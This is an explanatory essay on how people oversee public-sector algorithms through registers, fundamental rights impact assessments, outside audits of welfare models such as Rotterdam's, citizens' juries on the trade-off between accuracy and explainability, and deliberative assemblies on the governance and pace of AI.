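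Even a complete register would have addressed only part of the scandal. It could have disclosed the model and its use of nationality, but the ruinous repayment demands came from a harsh reading of the benefits law, which officials applied after the model had run.

### What a register entry contains

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, compare the standards that have followed. The Dutch national standard divides an entry into four parts:

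- general information, such as the system's name and the agency responsible;
- responsible use, including the purpose, the legal basis, the part that staff play in decisions and any impact assessments;
- functioning, which covers the data and the technique, including whether the system learns by itself;
- metadata about the entry.

The data field is free text with no separate place for training data, so an agency can leave out where its training examples came from and whether anyone checked them for bias. The Eurocities network developed a standard that requires a description of the training data and of how people can object, but cities adopt it voluntarily and nobody enforces it.

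Most registers elsewhere have similar gaps. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, examined 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The registers usually state a system's purpose but rarely cover appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation, which a claimant's adviser would probably want to know about first.

Agencies may also influence which questions they have to answer. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tracked AI systems through three releases of the US government's inventory. In 2024 agencies classified 272 of these uses as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later, 44 of them fell outside a new "high-impact" category, so the agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Most gave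 either no reason for the change or a stock sentence. Because entries have no permanent identification numbers, the researchers had to match many of them by title and description to track changes.

### Who reads the registers and who fills them in

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5 percent of the 433 AI systems that central government organisations had reported were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Not all of them had to be registered, and 167 were still experiments. The Dutch government later told parliament that ministries had agreed to register every high-risk algorithm by the end of 2025.

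Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which investigates the city's administration independently, identified more than 60 potentially risky algorithms, some of them very advanced, in its 2024 report *Kleur bekennen*. But by mid-September the city's register listed eight high-risk and twelve low-risk ones, according to the local government news site Gemeente.nu. The auditors could not tell how officials arrived at their risk ratings. They also objected that officials, rather than elected politicians, were deciding which ethical risks to accept.

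The auditors also could not work out whom the city wanted its register to inform, as de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues note in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). Peljto and colleagues summarise findings by the public administration researcher Nieuwenhuizen. Oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs, the readers best placed to use registers, told her that the entries were of limited use. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

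She also found that filling in an entry makes civil servants ask whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. She calls registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Similarly, Kari Spijker of the ACM, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, told NL Digital Government that registering its algorithms forced the ACM to decide what it counted as an algorithm.

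An agency could get much of this benefit from an internal list. Publishing the list also gives outsiders a chance to spot a bad answer, but only if the entry has enough detail and they know what to look for.

### A safety analysis of a welfare tool

De Troya and colleagues tested how much a register entry would help such a reader. They studied Avola, a tool that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to determine who is eligible for welfare benefits. A contractor turned the written benefit rules into software, and legal experts checked the result. Because Avola follows these rules rather than learning from past cases, it is close to the interpretable models that Rudin recommends, and a reader might expect it to be fairly safe.

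Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, three of them on algorithm governance and one as the product owner managing Avola's development. Two worked for municipal ombudsmen, whose investigations the city must cooperate with. The other two came from civil society organisations.

The researchers used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Engineers developed it for fields such as aviation, where an accident can happen even though every part works as designed. STPA therefore looks for failures of control. It has four steps:

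1. Identify the losses to prevent. For Avola these included wrongly denying someone benefits and leaving people unable to contest a decision.
2. Map who controls what, and what feedback they receive. The caseworker decides on an application with Avola's advice. Above her, the city's aldermen approve the tool, and they answer to the city council. Complaints and error reports should travel back up.
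3. Find the unsafe control actions. Someone may fail to act when needed, act when they shouldn't, or act too late. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation has failed to act when needed.
4. Build loss scenarios, which trace how an unsafe action could combine with other conditions to cause a loss.

The researchers drew a first version of the map from the register entry and public documents. In two three-hour workshops, one for city staff and one for outsiders, six of the eight participants each marked up a large printed copy. The researchers then merged the six maps and completed the rest of the analysis without the participants.

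Their scenarios follow a person who has wrongly lost benefits through one safeguard after another.

| Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A caseworker makes the final decision | Government records are out of date, and she trusts Avola because it "implements the law". Overruling it may mean writing a justification for quality-control staff. |
| The claimant can complain to the city | The complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city does not track error rates, so a fault in the rules could continue. |
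| An ombudsman can investigate | The city's rights assessment mentions "legal tests" of the software but does not describe them. |
| Someone can sue | Neither the register nor the full rights assessment contains the performance data that a claimant would need as evidence. |

An ombudsman's employee raised the problem of outdated records. Civil society staff questioned the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions and added complaint routes missing from the register, including the ombudsman. City staff explained the aldermen's role.

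Avola's register entry gives only "Yes" for its data protection and fundamental rights assessments. The city let the researchers read the rights assessment, and they found no evidence of rights violations in it. But the form's answer on how the city measures Avola's errors is that they happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

That answer is not good enough, because the city could count errors in a sample. Independent reviewers could take 300 random refusals, check the records and decide each case again. Even if they found no mistakes, the true rate might not be zero. If one refusal in 100 were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time:

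$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

In a city that refuses 2,000 applications a year, one in 100 would be 20 households.

The study is very small. It covers one tool in one city that was willing to cooperate, and no welfare applicants, caseworkers or software developers took part. The loss scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers do not show that anyone lost benefits in these ways. Six other people would probably have drawn a different map. The ombudsmen's staff added least to the map, and one said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

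However, the gaps in the documents do not depend on the number of participants, since anyone can confirm that an entry gives no assessment findings. Avola's transparent rules would not help a claimant whose record is out of date either.

### An impact assessment from screening to publication

An impact assessment should catch such problems before an agency starts using a system. *Article 27* of the EU AI Act will require public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most kinds of high-risk AI. The same duty will apply to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. According to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026), the duty begins on 2 December 2027.

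The Act specifies what an assessment must contain but leaves the method of rating risks open. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has written one for the European Commission's research directorate. His note, Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, is advice to applicants for EU research money and does not count as official guidance on the Act. It is still detailed enough to show what a welfare office would have to do with a model that scores benefit applications:

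1. **Screening.** The office decides whether the system is high-risk AI. A rule engine like Avola might escape here, because the Act's definition of AI may not include software that only follows rules written by people.
2. **Scoping.** It describes how and how often it will use the model, who will feel the effects, what could go wrong, who will supervise the model and how people can complain.
3. **Rating.** For each right, such as privacy or equal treatment, it judges how likely harm is, how many people the harm could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to put right. The result is a level: low, medium, high or very high.
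4. **Reducing the risk.** It chooses measures, such as removing an input or adding a human check, and considers what risk remains.
5. **Notification.** Under the Act, it sends the results to a national regulator, the market surveillance authority.
6. **Publication.** A public body puts a summary of the findings in an EU database. For systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control, the entry goes into a section that the public cannot see.

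Mantelero does not combine the ratings into one number, because an average could make a model look acceptable when it poses a low risk to privacy but a very high risk to equal treatment. He also argues that a data protection assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data, is no substitute, because in practice the people who write it pay little attention to other rights.

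Since 2019, Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that gives points for risk and for measures to reduce it, and combines them into a single score that places the system on one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Systems on the fourth level also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

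A Canadian official can see at once what follows from a high score. But a department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for protective measures gets a 15 percent reduction in its risk score. This can move a system from the bottom of the third level to the second, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. A department might earn those points by adding real protections or just by ticking more boxes. Outsiders can check the published answers, but they see only what the department wrote about itself.

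Neither system guarantees affected people a role in the process. The preamble to the AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, says that public bodies "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. In Canada, consultation earns points in the impact assessment. The Dutch rights assessment also encourages officials to involve citizens, but the city that uses Avola lacked the capacity to do so. Rotterdam's auditors found that their city had not acted on its promise to involve residents in developing algorithms.

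Campaigners want stronger impact assessments. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asks for meaningful engagement throughout the assessment and an effective remedy. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes the Article 27 duty as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond filling in a template. A separate CECU policy brief (2025) calls for published results and for assessments that can halt a system.

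Article 27 does not stop the office from using a system that receives a very high rating. The office must send its results to the regulator but does not have to wait for permission. EU data protection law is stricter on this point. If an assessment finds a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data, and the authority can forbid the processing.

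In the city that uses Avola, aldermen rely on the assessment when deciding whether to approve a system. Their review could be a real check, but they cannot weigh the risk of wrongful refusals if the assessment describes the errors as too marginal to count.

The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), found that many developers, sellers and users of AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. Mantelero told the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, that very few experts are available, though organisations could train their existing data protection officers.

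Even a good assessment achieves little if nobody follows it up. Utrecht's city auditors, the Rekenkamer Utrecht, found in *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) that officials mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks of algorithms. They recommended more central control and making ethics assessments less optional.

### Testing a system without its owner's explanation

Impact assessments and register entries depend on what the agency knows and chooses to write down, while an outside auditor tries to find out what the system actually does.

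In 2021, Rotterdam's auditors examined a model that scored welfare recipients for the risk that they were receiving money they were not entitled to. They warned in *gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam, 2021) that low literacy could act as a proxy for another characteristic and bias the results. Such inputs could lead the model to select people by ethnicity, even though the city had not intended it.

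The training data was also biased because it covered only people the city had already reinvestigated. Suppose 5 percent of recipients in both the north and the south of a city have been overpaid. In the north, officials check 200 people at random and find 10 overpayments, a rate of 5 percent. In the south, they check only the 50 people named in tip-offs and find 20, a rate of 40 percent. A model trained on those 250 files would learn that southerners are eight times as likely to have been overpaid, although the true rates are the same. The remedy is to check a random sample of recipients everywhere and train the model on the results.

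In parliamentary questions in the Tweede Kamer, MPs cited the auditors' finding that people on welfare could not possibly know why the algorithm had picked them out. The city stopped using the algorithm.

In March 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published a test of the same model. After filing freedom of information requests, reporters eventually obtained the model and its training data. They ran the model, which had 315 inputs, on invented recipients and changed one characteristic at a time to see how the risk score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score of an otherwise identical person.

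The reporters' method resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the auditor chooses which characteristic to change and can test the change on thousands of people. It shows how a model treats that characteristic, but not how many real women the city investigated unnecessarily, which also depends on their other characteristics and on what officials did with the scores. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model, so the reporters' investigation could not protect anyone from it, but it gave the public far more detail than a register entry would.

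Auditors without access to a model can sometimes collect its outputs from the people it affects. In Britain, 258 Uber drivers worked with university researchers and trade union organisers to pool their records of 1.5 million trips. They wanted to know the effects of Uber's dynamic pricing, in which software varies fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that after dynamic pricing was introduced, drivers' pay fell, Uber's share of fares rose, and drivers spent longer waiting for work.

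The drivers found a pattern that none of them could have proved from their own payslips, and they did so without Uber explaining its software. But the drivers who volunteered may differ from other drivers, and comparing pay before and after a change cannot rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. Welfare recipients would find it harder to use this method, because a fair comparison needs data from people the model never flagged, who have little reason to ask for their files.

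Civil society groups often have to ask the authority for documents. The Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom (2025) requested the impact assessments for algorithms in the country's ten largest municipalities, and eight missed the legal deadline for a decision. Public auditors have an advantage because the law gives them access. The national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, used this access to examine nine government algorithms, more than most outside groups could have examined, and found that six failed to meet its basic requirements.

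### Disclosure for watchdogs or for citizens

Because few citizens can use a register, both Nieuwenhuizen and de Troya and colleagues suggest designing it mainly for intermediaries, meaning ombudsmen, civil society organisations, journalists and researchers. These readers know which documents to ask for and can compare cases. The civil society staff in the Avola study thought people like themselves were much more likely than ordinary residents to file a freedom of information request.

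Rotterdam provides some support for the idea. Four days after the auditors published their 2021 report, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) wrote to the city council, asking it to stop profiling residents with algorithms until the city had established whether and how it could do so lawfully. Welfare recipients could hardly have made that case themselves, because they could not find out why the model had selected them.

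But different intermediaries want different information. In the Avola study, civil society staff wanted to know how the software worked, who had carried out the assessments and what they had found. The ombudsmen's staff cared more about what happened to the claimant, and one said the meeting with a caseworker was "the only human connection" on the whole map. A register built around technical documents would suit civil society staff much better than ombudsmen's staff.

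Intermediaries also choose their own priorities. A small organisation may spend a year on one welfare model and never look at the software that allocates social housing, and an ombudsman hears mainly from people who complain. Meijen and Gujela therefore also recommend making registers easier for citizens and non-experts to use.

Authorities can serve both audiences by writing separate texts for them. A letter refusing benefits could state that the office used Avola, list the data it relied on and give the ombudsman's address. The register could hold the full assessments, error rates for different groups, and a dated record of each version. Peljto and colleagues suggest something similar, a plain entry for general readers with links to technical documents for experts. The letter matters more to the individual claimant, who can use it to check her own data and find out where to get help, while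 others can use the technical file to find errors that affect thousands of people.

Even with better documents, the city would not have to respond to a civil society organisation's analysis, however damning. Rotterdam's auditors are in a stronger position because they report to an elected council. The city's executive formally answered their 2021 report and accepted all six recommendations. When the 2024 report found that problems remained, the council pressed the responsible alderman for a plan. Other watchdogs would be more effective if the law gave them the documents by a fixed date and required the executive to answer their findings in public before the council.

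## Citizens' juries and assemblies on AI

Auditors and journalists can find out what an AI system does, but they have no special authority to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for an explanation, or whether an office should use the system. Pollsters put such questions to the public, but most respondents have had little reason to study them. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge competing proposals. In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to reflect the population spends several days hearing evidence, questioning experts and making recommendations. An assembly is similar but usually larger.

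### How a jury works and how the result can be skewed

Two well-documented cases show the procedure in detail. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a national jury that met in 2023.

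1. The sponsor, the body that commissions the jury, sets the question. The British sponsors asked whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate, which suggests to jurors that explanations cost accuracy. The Australian question asked in which circumstances, "if any", health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Those two words left room for a refusal.
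2. Recruiters choose the members. In Australia they posted invitations to 6,000 randomly selected households. Only 109 eligible people replied, or 1.8 percent, and an algorithm picked a group that matched the population in age, gender, ancestry, education and place of residence. In Britain 451 people answered advertisements, and 32 of the 36 jurors came through one job website. Quotas can correct for age or schooling but not for an unusual interest in the subject.
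3. The organisers prepare the briefing and pick the witnesses. A three-person oversight panel checked the British materials for bias. In Australia the four experts reviewed drafts of one another's videos, and all four were also authors of the study. Experts who work together may share the same blind spots.
4. Jurors question the experts. The Australians posted questions online for more than a week and then listed what they still needed to know, and the researchers looked for material to fill the gaps. Jurors can still miss a problem that no witness has mentioned.
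5. Facilitators lead the discussion, mostly in small groups so that everyone speaks. A confident juror can dominate a table, and a facilitator can favour one view when summing up. The Australian facilitators belonged to the research team. In Britain the people who ran the juries took no part in analysing what jurors had said.
6. The jurors vote. The British juries voted anonymously on fixed options. The Australian jury wrote its own recommendations and kept those that at least 24 members supported. A high threshold like this proves broad agreement, but it also removes divisive proposals and rewards vague wording.
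7. The sponsor replies. It should promise beforehand to answer each recommendation in public, with reasons and by a fixed date. Otherwise it can adopt the recommendations it likes and ignore the rest.

People need money and time to serve as jurors. The British jurors received £500 for five days, plus £25 for expenses. The Australians received A$1,015, free travel and a borrowed computer if they needed one. The British organisers also matched jurors' existing views on automation to those in a national survey, so that enthusiasts or opponents would not be over-represented. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed citizens' juries in the 1970s and facilitated these two, describes the recruitment as random selection, but the organisers chose from people who had answered an advertisement.

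Even a perfect sample of the population may contain nobody whom the system affects. Suppose that a welfare fraud model has scored 1 percent of adults. The chance that 18 adults drawn at random include none of them is

$$0.99^{18}\approx 0.83$$

A jury assessing that model would probably consist entirely of people the model had never scored. They could still judge it fairly, but only if they heard from claimants, so the organisers would have to call claimants as witnesses or reserve seats for them.

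### Accuracy or explanation in four cases

The two British juries met for five days each in February and early March 2019, with 18 members apiece. A health research centre in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned them. Jurors spent the first two days on the basics of AI and data protection law, and heard one expert argue for putting performance first and another for putting explanation first. On the third and fourth days they considered four decisions that AI might make:

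- whether a patient has had a stroke;
- which patient should receive a donated kidney;
- which applicants an employer should shortlist;
- whether someone accused of a minor offence should face a charge or enter a rehabilitation programme.

In each case they could choose between the same three kinds of system.

| System | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A: expert system | Below a human expert | Full: a person can trace the reasoning from start to end |
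| B: random forest | Equal to a human expert | Partial: it is known which factors matter, but not how |
| C: deep learning | Above a human expert | None |

For each case, the jurors watched a video of someone from the field and listened to a computer scientist explain the three systems. They discussed the advantages and disadvantages in small groups, voted, and gave up to three reasons. They also said how important it was for the individual to receive an explanation. These are the combined votes of the 36 jurors:

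| Case | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Job screening | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the two health cases, jurors overwhelmingly preferred the most accurate system. They thought it would save lives and waste fewer kidneys, and some pointed out that stroke patients seldom ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis. One group in Coventry compared a patient who gets a kidney to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls came out.

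Jurors thought an explanation mattered more for job applicants because it could help them do better next time. They also doubted that there was a single best person for a job, which made accuracy a less meaningful goal. They argued most passionately about the criminal case. Some thought a computer could not judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend, and others wanted an explanation so the offender would know what to work on. No system won a majority in that case, but 28 of the 36 jurors chose one that offered at least some explanation.

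The lottery comparison works well for the patient who gets the kidney, but patients still waiting might want to know why the system passed them over and whether it used the right blood results. One juror worried that the data would favour people who were already healthier, since hospitals have few records of how transplants turn out for patients too ill to receive them. Another thought an explanation would matter only when something went wrong and an inquiry began. But an inquiry into a death would have little to examine if nobody could explain the system the hospital had bought.

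The two juries agreed closely on three of the cases but differed on job screening. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the random forest, the middle option, while the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems. Both juries had seen the same materials and heard the same presentations. If the sponsors had paid for only one jury, they would have found either a strong preference for the middle option or no preference, depending on the city. Running two juries cost more but showed which results were likely to recur with different jurors.

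Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses was another weakness. The health witnesses were a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, jurors heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would be using the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or an accused person. The choice of witnesses may therefore partly explain why the health votes differed from the others, though it is hard to say in which direction it influenced them. A rejected applicant might well have made jurors want explanations even more.

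### The missing option

In every case, more explanation meant less accuracy, so jurors could not choose a system that was both accurate and easy to explain. The organisers had set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear and consistent, and did not claim that the levels matched the performance of real systems.

Real systems do not always require a choice between accuracy and explainability. Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS, which is similar to the system in the jurors' criminal justice scenario, was about as accurate as COMPAS. Yet the jurors had to assume that the fully explained system would do worse than a human expert. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that simple models sometimes match complex ones, which removes the trade-off. The assumption is more reasonable for stroke diagnosis if the system reads brain scans, because simple rules work poorly on images.

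The votes therefore show what these jurors would choose if explainable systems really were less accurate. Because the organisers kept the accuracy gap between the systems consistent from case to case, the votes do not show how much extra accuracy jurors would require before giving up an explanation. Someone who would give up an explanation to prevent ten wrong diagnoses in every hundred might not give it up to prevent one. A better design would present different groups with different gaps, including a gap of zero, and look for the gap at which preferences change.

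A single accuracy figure also does not show which errors a system makes. Two stroke systems could each diagnose 90 out of 100 patients correctly, but one might mostly miss strokes while the other mostly raises false alarms. Jurors who care about saving lives would not rate the two equally.

McGrath (2021) reexamined the juries' findings in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the International Conference on Information Systems (ICIS). She used the idea of ambivalence (holding conflicting attitudes at the same time), added further metrics, and considered other forms of explanation. She concluded that the findings might have been different.

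Some jurors seem to have been ambivalent. In the kidney case, 13 jurors said an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three voted for a system that would provide one, so at least ten valued an explanation and still voted for the system without one. A headline saying that the public prefers accuracy in health care would match their votes but omit that they also cared about explanations. Given the option, they might have asked for the accurate system plus a copy of the patient's data and a doctor obliged to review any objection.

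The reported ballot had no option to leave the decision to people. In the criminal case, jurors doubted that software should handle such a complicated task without human involvement, and those who opposed any automation could only vote for the system they disliked least. Some of the 15 votes for system A may have come from these jurors.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances may not suit citizens' preferences or interests, and that policymakers should set different rules for different fields. The votes support different rules for choosing systems. They are a weaker argument against an individual right to an explanation, because a right exists partly to protect people whom the majority would overrule. Thirteen of 36 jurors is a large minority, and if a hospital can explain its system, telling a kidney patient why she is still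 waiting does not disadvantage the patients who don't ask.

The juries are a useful check on professional opinion, because people who design transparency rules could easily assume that patients want what doctors and lawyers want. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 doctors in which 88 percent preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them what they would give up for it.

### What the sponsors did with the advice

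The ICO was a good sponsor for a jury on explanations because it was already writing guidance on the subject with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. According to the Jefferson Center, the ICO planned to discuss the findings with developers, researchers and businesses at a series of workshops. Van der Veer and colleagues report that the juries informed the guidance, which advises organisations to consider the context in which they use AI and its effect on the people concerned.

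That advice fits the votes, but it is so general that the ICO might have written it without the juries. Van der Veer and colleagues do not identify a passage that the jurors changed. If the ICO had published a list of the juries' conclusions with its response to each, readers could see what 36 people achieved in five days.

The Australian jury had more freedom than the British ones. Its 30 members worked online for fifteen days and then met in Sydney for three, though two missed the final meeting because of illness. They agreed on fifteen recommendations, thirteen of them unanimously. The most important were a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it, chaired by someone from outside the health system. The jury also recommended that regulators approve a system only if it performed at least as well as current practice, that reporting of bad outcomes be mandatory,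 and that staff be trained before they used a system on patients.

The Australians wrote their own proposals, so they could raise matters that no sponsor had put on a ballot, such as public ownership of medical software. This also made their recommendations less precise. For example, they recommended that the authorities "encourage and consider" free and open-source software, and a health department could comply with that by discussing such software without adopting any. They had also heard evidence mainly about screening and diagnosis, but many of their recommendations covered health care in general.

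University researchers convened this jury, and their study mentions no commitment by a health department to respond to it. Observers from several organisations with a professional interest in AI or patient involvement attended the final three days. The recommendations are a clear statement of informed public values, as Carter and colleagues tell decision-makers, but a minister who disagreed with them would not have to explain why. Any influence would also be hard to trace. For example, the jury wanted the regulator to examine a system's training data, which Carter and colleagues note that Australia's medical device regulator already does.

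A British project from 2025 had more effect, though its sample was chosen much less carefully. The Department for Education commissioned a "distributed dialogue" on generative AI, in which teachers used a toolkit to run discussions in their classrooms. Over six weeks it collected the views of more than 1,000 students, including some with additional educational needs. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reports that students stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers, and that the project led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools.

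The classroom discussion was not a jury, because nobody drew the students at random and it was much shorter than five days of evidence. The claim of influence also comes from Connected by Data, which lists the project among its own work, and Davies does not specify what the department changed. If he is right, though, the weakest of the three samples had the most direct effect on policy, probably because the department controlled the standards and had itself asked for the students' views. The department may also have found it easy to agree with students who said that teachers matter. Advice to abandon a favourite product would have been harder to accept.

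### Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertising

Taiwan's digital ministry used a large random sample to recruit a deliberative assembly that would help it make policy on online advertisements that used AI-generated fakes to defraud people. Audrey Tang, the digital minister from 2016 to 2024, explains in a transcript on archive.tw that the government did not want to censor the internet, so it sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what it should do. From those who responded, it chose 447 people to match the population and seated them at tables of ten. A ministry official, in a 2024 transcript on archive.tw, says the assembly took place on 23 March 2024.

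AI helped facilitate the discussions but contributed no views. Participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea could advance. This strict rule suits a subject like fraud, where almost everybody wants the same result and the disagreement is over means. It would work less well for a welfare model that harms a small minority. If one person at a table had been wrongly accused of fraud and the other nine had never claimed benefits, the nine could block her complaint by remaining unconvinced.

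Taiwan has also used online consultation to prepare legislation. In a transcript published by moda, the digital ministry, Tang says that one such process, vTaiwan, had led to half a dozen laws and regulations, including rules for Uber. These accounts come from the politician most closely associated with the method, but they describe a government that asks for advice because it is about to act, which the Australian jury lacked.

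### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Campaigners now want international bodies to listen to assemblies as well. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Connected by Data and the ISWE Foundation had begun planning a "Citizens' Track" in an online workshop with the Swiss foreign ministry, and they launched a white paper at a side event.

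*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper by Tim Davies and three co-authors, proposes connecting local discussions to international negotiations. People would meet in their own communities, in formats ranging from short conversations to formal citizens' assemblies. Their conclusions would reach the negotiators through what the paper calls "docking points". In his submission to the UN, Davies gives two examples, a contribution to the agenda before the meeting and a slot on the agenda. He also wants a permanent mechanism to track how public contributions affected the discussions and report back to the contributors.

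Davies cites the Global Citizens' Assembly as a model. It chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate policy in connection with the COP30 summit. They spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject before making recommendations.

Docking points would help, because an assembly that reports after the diplomats' meeting has ended will change nothing. But a slot on the agenda gives citizens only the right to speak, which is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Tracking citizens' influence would help more, because there would at least be a record when a government ignored a recommendation. The campaign does not yet have a way to track this. Three weeks after the Geneva meeting, the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for how the next Dialogue could support it, and in September it was still designing its toolkit for community assemblies.

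The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks AI is developing too fast to wait for in-person assemblies everywhere. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she proposed a three-tier consultation. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and what it should never do, and language models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. National and local assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and finally a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

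Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. Chatbot users do not represent humanity, and she cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. The companies would also own the software that asked the questions and summarised the answers, which would give them control over how the public's views were reported. The later tiers would correct this, but if the money or political interest ran out after the first, the companies could describe the resulting document as the will of the people.

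She does not expect the final text to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but campaigners can still use to hold them to account.

### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang gave a global assembly a more specific job. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI, the most powerful systems. The Trump administration had rejected a slowdown. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) found that 55 to 77 percent of American adults, depending on the poll and its wording, thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

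Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Tang, argues that companies and governments are in a "stag hunt". In this game, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he suspects that the others will do so. With invented numbers, the choice facing one of two rival countries might look like this:

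| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each number is the value of the outcome to the country making the choice. If it thinks that its rival will slow down with probability $p$, it should slow down too when

$$4p>3p+2(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is greater than two-thirds. Neither country has to be forced. Each needs enough confidence in the other, and Landemore and Tang say that this takes two things, a way to verify what the other side is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators close access to their systems, but evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

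This argument depends on the table's value of 3 for racing ahead alone. If that value were 5, a country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness could change that. President Trump, whom Hendrix quotes as saying "whoever wins AI, wins", is in effect claiming that the value is 5. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. An assembly might help persuade voters of that, but governments would have to be the ones to believe it.

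A citizens' assembly would be better at setting a limit on AI development than at checking whether anyone had kept to it. After hearing evidence, ordinary people can weigh the risks and benefits of faster development. But they would have to rely on inspectors to find out whether a laboratory was secretly training a larger model than allowed, and only governments and companies can grant the access those inspectors would need.

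The American and Chinese governments might not trust the assembly either. If it had 100 members, allocated by each country's share of world population, about four would be American and seventeen Chinese. The American government could doubt that the Chinese members were free to speak, and the Chinese government could distrust the choice of experts.

### The case against "democratizing AI"

Some philosophers think that more public participation is the wrong goal. The best-known critic is Johannes Himmelreich, whose *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) opposes calls for more people to take a greater part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections:

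- AI does not create the kind of power that would require this participation to make it legitimate.
- Existing institutions already govern much of what AI does.
- Participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own.
- It is morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks things too.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that people want it to cure.

Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive bodies that carry out public decisions more democratic, so he does not oppose democracy in AI governance.

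*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out Himmelreich's first objection in more detail. Participation is slow and expensive, and may lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. It could be justified when an institution coerces people, affects their whole lives, or draws them into a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI does none of these things in its own right, and that where it seems coercive, as in courts or government, the coercion already existed.

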